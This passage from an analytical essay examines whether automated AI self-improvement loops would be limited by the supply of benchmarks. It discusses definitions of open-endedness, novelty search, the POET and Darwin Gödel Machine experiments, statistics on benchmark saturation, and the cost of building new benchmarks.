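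Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose earlier work Reed draws on, now rejects even that. An earlier essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do jobs across the economy and learn as they go. By November 2026, Patel expected automated AI research to lead to systems as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He argues that AI research resembles the well-defined mathematical problems that AI now solves readily. A laboratory can try a new recipe and find out whether it makes training more efficient or models smarter.

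Cindy Wu objected on X that before anyone can climb a metric they have to define it, and that turning a vague goal into a metric that nobody can game is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers with a list of metrics:

- a model's loss on held-out text, which measures how badly it predicts writing it has not trained on;
- the time it takes to master a video game it has never seen;
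- whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity;
- the number of open mathematical problems it can solve.

None of these needs customers. The list is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI research has no usable targets, but it doesn't answer part of Wu's objection, because someone still has to find out whether each metric remains reliable under heavy optimisation. Held-out loss has the best record so far. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. The figures are for log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so the same test still showed progress after more than three years. But the test text came from OpenAI's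 own codebase, and code is the field where Reed already expects fast progress.

### Would much faster learning defeat the argument?

People learn many skills from a handful of examples, while language models usually need far more. If AI researchers closed that gap, a shortage of practice data might stop mattering. Reed has two replies to this argument.

The first is that the field has a poor record of improving sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each example. Reed says that most of the gains in what models achieve with a given amount of computing came from better data, not better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports this at small scale. Patel and Han paired model designs with public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained models for each pairing, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better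 data had made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more so.

This helps Reed less than it seems to. The study measures how much computing a model needs, and cleaner data can reduce that without helping the model learn more from a single rare example. In the reply to Wu, Patel says the data gains came mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers produced without being experts in any other field. Automated researchers could do the same work inside a data centre, where Reed expects progress to stall.

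Reed's second reply is that if there is no relevant data, no improvement in efficiency will help. That is correct, but it only rules out learning without any contact with the world. A system that needed 10,000 real negotiations to become a good negotiator would have to be in wide use. If it needed 20, a company could arrange them with a few willing customers in a month. Reed could therefore be right that systems need contact with the world, but if they could learn from much less data, most of the case for deploying them throughout the economy would disappear.

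Continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, raises the same possibility. Perhaps the isolated researchers could design an excellent learner, release it, and let it pick up the skills they hadn't taught it. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without varied real problems to test them on, and points out that evolution had such problems.

This is the weakest of Reed's replies. To compare two learning algorithms, researchers need problems that are new to both, but those problems don't have to come from the economy. Patel's unfamiliar video games would be enough to start with. Someone would have to supply enough varied games, which is the problem problem again, though coding agents could now do much of the work. Neither Reed nor Patel can show whether an algorithm that learns games quickly would also quickly learn to negotiate or run a company.

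If it did, much of the shortage Leibo and colleagues described would disappear. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that a learner as capable as a human would make it pointless to keep training models on one verifiable skill after another, and laboratories would have little reason to buy a separate environment for each. Such a learner would still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish before it knew whether its drug had worked.

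## The case that set targets cannot replace open-endedness

Some researchers think a loop would get stuck even if good benchmarks took no effort to make and arrived as soon as it needed them. They argue that nobody can write down in advance the series of targets that leads to a distant goal. Such benchmarks would solve the problem problem and end Reed's worry about waiting for the world, but they would not remove this obstacle.

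Hughes and colleagues make the broadest claim, that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. They define superhuman AI as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They think a system is unlikely to reach that level by learning from a fixed stock of human data, partly because people seldom record how they arrived at a discovery. In their view, it has to propose ideas, test them against evidence and build on the ones that survive. A self-improvement loop driven by benchmarks already does some of this, so whether their claim rules out relying on benchmarks depends largely on what counts as open-ended.

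### What the definition asks for

In the formal version, an observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which can be anything from aircraft designs to successive versions of an AI agent. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

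- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops learning will therefore always meet a later artifact that is harder to predict, but continuing to watch makes any given artifact easier to predict.

In a toy example, each design a system produces contains all the ideas in the previous design plus one more, so design 8 contains eight ideas. The loss is the number of ideas in a design that the observer has not met yet, which is T − t for design T after the observer has seen t designs. Someone who has seen three designs has a loss of 2 on design 5 and 5 on design 8, so later designs are harder to predict. Once that person has seen six designs, the loss on design 8 falls from 5 to 2, so seeing more designs makes it easier to predict, and the system meets both conditions.

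Now suppose the system adds ideas only to raise its score on a benchmark, and the benchmark rewards just ten of them. Every design after the tenth is a copy of the tenth. For the observer who stopped at three designs, the loss stays at 7 from design 10 onward, so the novelty condition fails. A second benchmark that rewarded ten more ideas would start the process again. The definition therefore doesn't rule out a succession of benchmarks, provided it never ends and each benchmark brings in something new.

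An agent's progress can slow even when it has a very large set of tasks to learn from. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. An automatic curriculum chose the tasks that the agent could learn most from, but new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network, and call such a system finitely open-ended.

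A system can also look open-ended without improving. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person reading ever more complex articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The articles keep surprising the reader, and earlier ones help with later ones, until the reader's memory is full. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make a related objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, that an agent can keep producing new, learnable behaviour without discovering anything that helps it perform better.

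Zhu and Van Roy instead ask how much an agent needs to know about its environment to reach a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing that amount in proportion to the time it spends there. An environment with a finite set of actions cannot be open-ended, because picking one of N actions takes at most log₂ N bits of information. A benchmark of 100 questions with four options each has 4^100 possible answer sheets, so picking one takes at most 200 bits.

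They also construct an open-ended environment with one unchanging reward rule. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden effect on the reward. The effects average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about one switch in six helps. The agent may turn on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their effects plus noise. There are always more good switches to find, and the environment stays open-ended even if a formula maps the average reward into the range between 0 and 1.

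So a single set target can keep an agent learning forever if there is enough to learn in pursuing it. But the switches are an easy case, because the agent can find them in any order. Critics of set targets worry mainly about problems where the order of discoveries matters and nobody knows the right order.

### Stepping stones and novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use a finger trap to illustrate how a set target can mislead a search. The trap is a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out, and they escape by first pushing their fingers further in. A score for how far the fingers have come out would penalise that step. Lehman and Stanley call such a score "deceptive", and they call the intermediate states it fails to reward "stepping stones". *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that a more ambitious goal gives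 a search less guidance.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman et al., 2020) applies the idea to the history of technology. The computer came from vacuum tubes and electricity, which people had developed for unrelated reasons, and not from making the abacus faster. A benchmark for calculations per second, set in 1800, would have produced better abacuses rather than a computer.

This is an objection to the reach premise, that a loop needs only a target somewhat beyond its present ability. Every target in a series could meet this condition and the series could still lead to a dead end. Setting targets for the stepping stones as well could prevent this, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that researchers have done it successfully. But it takes close knowledge of the problem, and they think the stepping stones to ambitious goals may be impossible to identify beforehand.

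Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and selects whatever behaves most differently from what came before. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze, using an evolutionary algorithm to design the small neural networks that steered them. One version of the search favoured robots that finished closest to the exit in a straight line. The other favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished. More exactly, a robot's novelty was

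ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where x is its final position, the μᵢ are the k nearest final positions among current robots and an archive of earlier ones, and dist is the squared distance. A third version selected robots at random. The number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the exit was:

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
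| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to solve the medium maze, against 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. The hard maze has dead ends that come near the exit, and a robot has to move well away from the exit before it can get there. Rewarding closeness was no better there than choosing at random.

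Straight-line distance is a poor score for a maze. Anyone with a map could instead measure distance along the corridors, or place markers on the route and reward the robot for reaching each in turn. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking target can be useless, but not that every series of targets fails. For a scientific problem, though, there may be no map to use in choosing better targets.

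The last row of the table shows the weakness of novelty search. With two walls missing, a robot could always end up somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search also depended on Lehman and Stanley's decision to measure novelty by a robot's final position. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language models, similarly criticises most definitions of open-endedness because they require researchers to choose the dimensions of analysis in advance, although an open-ended system may produce novelty along dimensions that nobody thought of.

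### POET: inventing the obstacle courses along with the walkers

The maze experiment compared one fixed target with no target. An experiment at Uber AI Labs comes closer to testing a succession of targets. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that invents two-dimensional obstacle courses while it trains two-legged walkers to cross them. The courses have gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

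POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. It repeatedly does three things:

1. It makes new courses by randomly changing the settings of courses whose walkers already score at least 200. It discards any new course on which the walker it starts with scores below 50 or above 300, since these are too hard or too easy, and gives priority to the courses least like earlier ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 random variations of the walker's neural network and adjusts the network towards the ones that scored well.
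3. It tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The last step produced unexpected stepping stones. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET then created a course with small stumps and put a copy of this walker on it. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one. After further training there, it scored 349, while the kneeling walker reached only 309 when it stayed on flat ground and trained with the same amount of computing.

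Wang and colleagues then checked whether simpler methods could solve the courses that POET had invented and solved. They first trained new walkers directly on five of these courses, making five attempts at each, with up to 16,000 training steps per attempt. The best scores on the five courses were 17.9, 39.6, 13.6, 24.0 and 19.2, all far below 230. Some walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

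The second control was a step-by-step curriculum. It began on flat ground, and each new course either kept an obstacle setting the same or raised it by one step, with equal probability, until the setting matched the target course. A walker moved on once it scored 200, the same threshold that POET used for creating new courses. The researchers took 18 target courses from three POET runs and made five attempts at each. They sorted the targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard hard version of the task. The curriculum often solved courses that met one condition but failed on those that met two or three.

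In a third control, they ran POET without letting walkers move between courses. This version never solved a course that met all three conditions, but the full version did.

The 2020 follow-up repeated the comparison with more varied terrain, a second training method, PPO, and 15 target courses from the early, middle and late stages of five POET runs. The new curriculum started with a flattened copy of the target and raised its hills by 2% of their full height at a time. Both direct training and this curriculum could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on late ones. Direct training solved none of the late courses with either method.

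These are good controls, though they favour POET in two ways. POET had already solved all the target courses, and Wang and colleagues say that it can't guarantee solving a course chosen in advance. The computing budgets were also less equal than they seem. Each curriculum run got as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors, with an allowance for transfers. But the full POET run was training up to 20 walkers at a time, and someone who wanted only that one course would have needed enough computing to train them all.

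### How much like a human curriculum was it?

The curriculum in the first POET paper was an automatic rule that made obstacles bigger. A person watching the walker freeze in front of a gap would probably try something else, such as reducing the penalty for falling or adding a course that teaches it to stand. People also work on many benchmarks at once and carry methods between them, as they did with the Transformer, which first succeeded at translation. In that respect AI research looks more like POET than like the curriculum that POET outperformed.

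People are much slower, however. Wang and colleagues (2020) point out that when humans choose which tasks to transfer skills between, they only make the transfers whose value they recognise. POET tries transfers without anyone having to recognise their value first. In each of its three main runs, it tested walkers from other courses on a course nearly 19,000 times, and in about half of those tests the visitor replaced the course's current walker.

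The experiments also don't show whether POET won because it invented its own courses or because it worked on many courses and let walkers move between them. The run without transfers suggests that inventing courses was not enough. Neither paper compares POET with a run in which people write a varied set of courses beforehand and walkers can move freely among them.

The Innovation Engine, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues (2019) describe, evolved pictures that an image-recognition network would confidently assign to particular categories. People fixed the categories in advance, but a picture could switch to another category whenever it scored better there. Successful pictures often passed through categories that seemed unrelated to their final one. A broad enough collection of set targets can therefore contain useful stepping stones that nobody planned. This suggests that a self-improvement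 loop should work on many benchmarks side by side and keep the old ones, instead of replacing each with a harder version.

POET itself depended on possibilities that people had chosen. The original version stopped finding worthwhile new courses after about 20,000 iterations because it had only a few kinds of obstacle to vary. The 2020 version could generate almost any landscape and was still finding new courses after 60,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues expected that it too would eventually run out of courses that its walker could physically cross.

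### Open-ended search towards a fixed target

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same idea of stepping stones when it keeps old agents in an archive and sometimes builds on weak ones. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps by changing one part of the system at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
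| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, but this is a fairly weak test, since a single bad edit then becomes the basis for everything after it. A stronger alternative, always editing the best agent, got about two thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The remaining third is some evidence that stepping stones help, as is the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, which includes two agents that scored lower than their parents. On Polyglot, though, the gap between the full system's 38% and the alternative's 30% is only four tasks out of 50.

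Every version in the table had the same fixed benchmark as its target. The results, like those of the maze experiment, support open-ended search as a way to reach a better score. They don't show whether the targets themselves need to be open-ended, so a supporter of successive benchmarks can accept the use of an archive and still choose benchmarks as the targets.

Researchers don't always separate the two claims. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls Hyperagents fully open-ended because that system can also edit its own improvement step, even though its tasks are fixed. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires a system to also be able to revise its concepts and the criteria for success.

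### Where the open-endedness sits

The best reply to this argument is that the people, benchmarks and loop together may already be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues' definition doesn't limit what counts as the system. Their informal example is a research laboratory, where the artifacts are its papers and the observer is a student at another laboratory. Reading the earlier papers helps the student anticipate the next one, but a more surprising paper always comes later. If a laboratory and its researchers count as an open-ended system, a laboratory that writes benchmarks for a self-improvement loop could count as one too.

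Hughes and colleagues come close to making this reply. They say that today's language models are not open-ended because each learns from a fixed dataset, but concede that companies retrain models on new data, including some from the models' conversations with people, so one could argue that the data is not really fixed. They also sketch a joint system in which humans and AI build on each other's knowledge, and suggest that human choices could drive it. Woolley and Stanley built a small version for a deceptive maze, where a person picks out interesting behaviour on a screen and novelty search automates the rest of the search.

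On this view, the individual loop never needed to be open-ended. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) gives a general reason to look outside the loop, arguing that a finite system can't be an unlimited source of novelty, so any endless novelty must come from elsewhere. The people who write benchmarks can also meet the stricter standard in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, because they can decide that an old measure of success was the wrong one.

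This reply defends the succession of benchmarks but concedes part of the critics' case. The loop can do without open-endedness only because the people who supply its benchmarks have some. If they merely keep making the last test harder, they follow a curriculum like the one that failed on POET's courses. They also have to keep understanding what the loop produces. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system stops being open-ended for human observers once those observers can no longer learn from it. By then, people would probably struggle to choose its next target.

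The definition also places no requirement on speed, because t counts artifacts, not days. In the toy case, the system could wait a week or a century for its next benchmark, and the sequence would still meet both conditions as long as each new design contained a new idea. But the length of the wait matters a great deal for a self-improvement loop. If people are the open-ended part, the supply of targets again limits the loop. Automating their work means building an AI system that can do what the critics say a set target can't.

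## How fast benchmarks saturate

If people supply the targets, how often they need new ones depends on how long each one lasts. Akhtar and colleagues counted how many benchmarks had saturated at different ages, rather than directly timing how long each took. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had a current leaderboard, then added others to cover more languages and formats, for a total of 60.

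### An index of saturation

For each benchmark, they took the scores of the five best models. If s₁ is the top score and s₅ the fifth, both written as fractions, the standard error of the gap between them is

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m),

where m is an "effective" number of questions. Dividing the gap by this error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high and anything below 0.3 low, with "very high" and "very low" bins at the extremes.

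The effective number of questions is the square root of the actual number, so a benchmark with 400 questions counts as having 20. They chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

Suppose the best model on the 400-question benchmark scores 94% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The standard error is √(0.0564/20 + 0.09/20), or 8.6 points, so R is 0.47 and the index is about 0.80, which is high. If they scored 70% and 40% instead, the standard error would be 15 points, R would be 2, and the index would be about 0.02, which is low.

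Without the square root, all 400 questions would count, so the standard error for the scores of 94% and 90% would drop to 1.9 points and the index to about 0.01. The same scores would then move from high saturation to low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole sample, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same bin. The index is therefore better for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated than for counting how many are saturated.

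By the main version of the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Counting every question would lower every benchmark's index and probably this total. The 29 include benchmarks where the leading models tie well below a perfect score, such as LiveBench, which has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend is not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference either, though only four benchmarks were private. At the overall saturation rate, all four would remain unsaturated by chance about 7% of the time, so even if privacy completely prevented saturation, the effect would have been hard to detect.

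In their abstract, Akhtar and colleagues credit expert curation with making benchmarks more resilient, but the evidence for this is thin. The crowdsourced benchmarks in their sample were older than the expert-written ones, and they say in the body of the paper that age confounds the comparison. They also found less saturation in benchmarks with more questions, but some of that result comes from the formula for their saturation index, which includes the number of questions.

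### Models can tie while a loop still improves

The index measures whether a benchmark can distinguish the leading models from one another. A self-improvement loop needs a benchmark that can show whether the system's next change to itself helped, and a benchmark can do one of these well but not the other.

The benchmark on which the top model scores 70% and the fifth scores 40% easily separates the models. But a self-improvement loop whose current version scores 70% could not use it to detect a one-point gain, because the standard error of the difference between two versions' scores is about 3.2 points even when all 400 questions count.

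A saturated benchmark can still be useful for a self-improvement loop that starts with a low score. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, but the Darwin Gödel Machine started at 20% on the same benchmark.

Scores can keep rising after the best models tie on a benchmark. In late 2025, the five best models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which is high saturation by the index. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives scores between 92.6% and 96.0% for six newer models on the same test. In the same table, six models score between 67.4% and 74.1% on DeepSWE. Those scores were probably not a ceiling either, since Iacob and colleagues' agent reached 82.1% on held-out tasks.

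Some clusters of top scores may be harder to break up. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to different types of task. The top scores were nearly perfect on the maths benchmarks with high saturation, but on most writing benchmarks the best models tied well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that the quality of writing depends partly on things the prompt doesn't contain, such as the reader's taste. If that is right, a self-improvement loop would gain little from a harder writing benchmark and would instead need better information about what readers want.

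### How long individual benchmarks lasted

Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* follows several maths benchmarks from release to saturation. The table below lists them alongside three newer tests.

| Benchmark | Released | Best score near release | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Dataset (school maths) | 2019 | about 35% | over 90% in 2023 | 4 years |
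| GSM8K (word problems) | 2021 | – | 92% in 2023 | 2 years |
| MATH (school competitions) | 2021 | about 5% | 94.8% in 2024 | 3 years |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 87.7% in late 2025 | 2 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.3% | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | – | 99.9% in September 2026 | 6 months |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. In July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the top score of 6.3%, and most leading models solved none of the problems (Wolf, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, 2025). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. By then AI had solved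 every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

Part of the jump from 38% to 88% came from repairs to the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were corrected and seven were removed. If the old version had marked every answer to those 19 problems wrong, the highest possible score would have been 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about 61% of that maximum. Models' scores would then have levelled off near 62%, making the test look too hard. Epoch AI had not expected this many errors. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it assumed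 an error rate of 10% and considered that conservative.

Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI lacked and only 25% of those it had. (The difference was not statistically significant.)

For most loops, Tier 4 would have been useful for much less than 14 months. A loop built on one of the models that scored 0% in July 2025 would have received no signal from it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had about one of the 41 private problems left to solve.

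ARC-AGI-3 saturated even faster. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. It was released in March 2026, according to Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model got this score with a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With a simpler scaffold, which carried forward only the notes the model wrote, its best score was 62.7%. The 37-point difference came from the scaffold, which is the part of the system that the Darwin Gödel Machine edits, so a loop starting from the simpler scaffold would still have had a lot of room to improve.

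### Tests that still have room

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from 2025, has saturated more slowly. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the top five models were 11.4 points apart and the index was only 0.22. Since then, five Anthropic models have scored between 63.6% and 65.0% using tools such as web search. Applying the formula to those scores gives an index of about 0.98, even though about a third of the exam remains unsolved. But these models come from one company and may share gaps. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, so the exam still separates some leading models.

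Newer coding benchmarks have already replaced SWE-bench Verified. R&D World's June 2026 table lists Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI considers only about 70% of that benchmark's tasks sound, so Mythos 5 must be passing some of the broken ones. Further gains on SWE-bench Pro would be hard to interpret.

Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, is a better example of a successful replacement. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1 and 44.5% on version 4.0, which gave it about 40 more points of room to improve. Version 4.0 also separated the leading models again, with GPT-6 Astra first at 57.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%. FrontierCode, another recent coding benchmark, separates the top models less well. The best three in OpenAI's table all score about 53% on its main set, within 0.2 points of each other.

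Sometimes fresh tasks of the same type are enough to make a saturated benchmark useful again. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have been exposed to these flaws before, so it built another version from flaws of the previous three months. On the new version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, but either way the new version left room for higher scores.

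A benchmark with fresh questions will still saturate if their difficulty stays the same. First Proof is a dynamic benchmark, one whose tasks people replace or extend as models improve. Mathematicians write a new batch of research problems for each round. Skuse says that the best systems solved around half of the first batch, early in 2026. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system had solved nine of the ten problems in the third batch, and that the systems had solved all ten between them. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench also renew their questions, and both had high or very high saturation in Akhtar and colleagues' study.

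Maths already has a much harder successor benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom). It consists of 68 conjectures that mathematicians had not settled by August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored 0%. Scores can still rise across almost the whole scale, but the benchmark can't yet guide a self-improvement loop built on any of those four models.

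### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

The shrinking lifetimes in the table may not be evidence for Skuse's view that a new maths benchmark is less and less likely to last more than a year. A list of saturated benchmarks will show this pattern even when nothing has changed, because it leaves out the recent benchmarks that are still in use. Suppose benchmarks have always been equally likely to last one, two, three, four, five or six years. By the end of 2026, all those from 2020 have saturated, after an average of 3.5 years. Of those from 2024, only the ones that lasted one or two years have saturated, so their average is 1.5 years.

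Quick saturation is also not new. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, and sorted 1,079 curves of record scores over time by shape. In 378 of them (35%), the score came close to its final level early and then flattened. Another 460 rose steadily, and 241 stayed flat before a late jump. Ott and colleagues already thought that early flattening had become more common in recent years.

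Ott and colleagues' 35% can't be compared directly with Akhtar and colleagues' 48%, because a flat curve may only mean that researchers lost interest in the benchmark. Only half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Ott and colleagues also left out curves with fewer than five record scores or less than a year of data, so a benchmark that saturated in six months, like ARC-AGI-3, could not have been included.

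The data do support the idea that short-lived benchmarks became more numerous. Researchers began creating language benchmarks much faster between 2015 and 2018. If scores on a third of benchmarks always flatten early, a year with 30 new benchmarks produces ten short-lived ones, and a year with 300 produces a hundred. Researchers would see far more short-lived benchmarks even though the typical lifetime had not changed.

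A fairer test would follow every benchmark from a given year and record how many saturated within, for example, two years. Nobody seems to have done this, but Akhtar and colleagues' age groups allow a rough check. In their youngest group, 42.9% of benchmarks had saturated. If all of these benchmarks were a full two years old, 75% would saturate by the age of five at the same rate. The actual figure for benchmarks over five years old was 54.5%, which suggests that older benchmarks saturated more slowly when they were young. But the study may also have missed some of the oldest saturated benchmarks, because it excluded benchmarks without current scores, and researchers often stop updating a leaderboard after its benchmark saturates. A better model can also break a tie between earlier models, so that a benchmark no longer counts as saturated.

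Successive tests from the same makers are more convincing, since each one is supposed to be harder than the last. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, ARC-AGI-2 from 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 from 2026. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored at least 95% on all three, so the first version lasted up to seven years, the second less than two years and the third six months. In FrontierMath, too, extra difficulty delayed saturation by almost no time. Epoch AI made Tier 4 much harder than Tiers 1–3, but *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the easier tiers.

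Benchmarks in maths and abstract reasoning, where models have improved very quickly, probably saturate sooner than they used to. The evidence that benchmarks in general are saturating sooner is much weaker, and Humanity's Last Exam is a clear exception.

All these lifetimes also come from a period when people directed most AI research. If a self-improvement loop made progress ten times faster, a test like FrontierMath Tier 4 would last about six weeks, and its successor would have to be ready by then.

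## What a harder benchmark costs in money and time

Making a successor benchmark involves thinking of suitable tasks, writing them, getting experts to review them and setting up the grading. Many benchmarks also need human baselines, in which people attempt the tasks to show whether they can be done and how long they take. Every run of the finished benchmark then uses computing power.

For years, benchmark builders saved time and money by using text-only tasks that experts could do in several hours and that had easily graded answers. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this standard approach obsolete because models have saturated so many tests of this kind. Builders can still add images, set much longer tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or go beyond what experts can do, but all of these tend to take more time and money.

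Some new tests still take little money or time to make. At a staff outing, people from Epoch AI laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make an interesting image-based benchmark in about a week.

### Ideas, reviews and baselines

AI models do most of the writing for the cheaper benchmarks. *FinInteract* (2026), a set of ambiguous questions about financial filings, cost $0.31 in model fees per accepted question, or about $54 for all 173. This excludes the cost of having people spot-check 10–20% of them. Much of the money went on finding something worth asking. Only about one passage in nine led to an accepted question, and roughly half of the fees were spent on passages that the system rejected.

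Expert review is far more expensive. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report from a set of documents. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates the cost of GDPval's reviews by assuming 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review. That comes to about 12,000 hours, or $566,296 at each occupation's average wage. The estimate excludes the cost of writing the tasks, and the 109 minutes is the time for grading models' answers, which is a different job from reviewing tasks.

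The total depends heavily on whose time the builder needs. The estimate implies a rate of about $47 an hour, but PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys and $170 for another group of specialists. At $170, the same reviews would cost about $2 million.

The 2023 science test GPQA cost on the order of $100,000, which shocked many academics at the time. Human baselines for today's longer tasks can cost ten times as much. For example, collecting two baselines for each of 50 new tasks that take an expert 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. That would cost $544,000 at $170 an hour and $1.28 million at $400, not including the cost of the tasks themselves.

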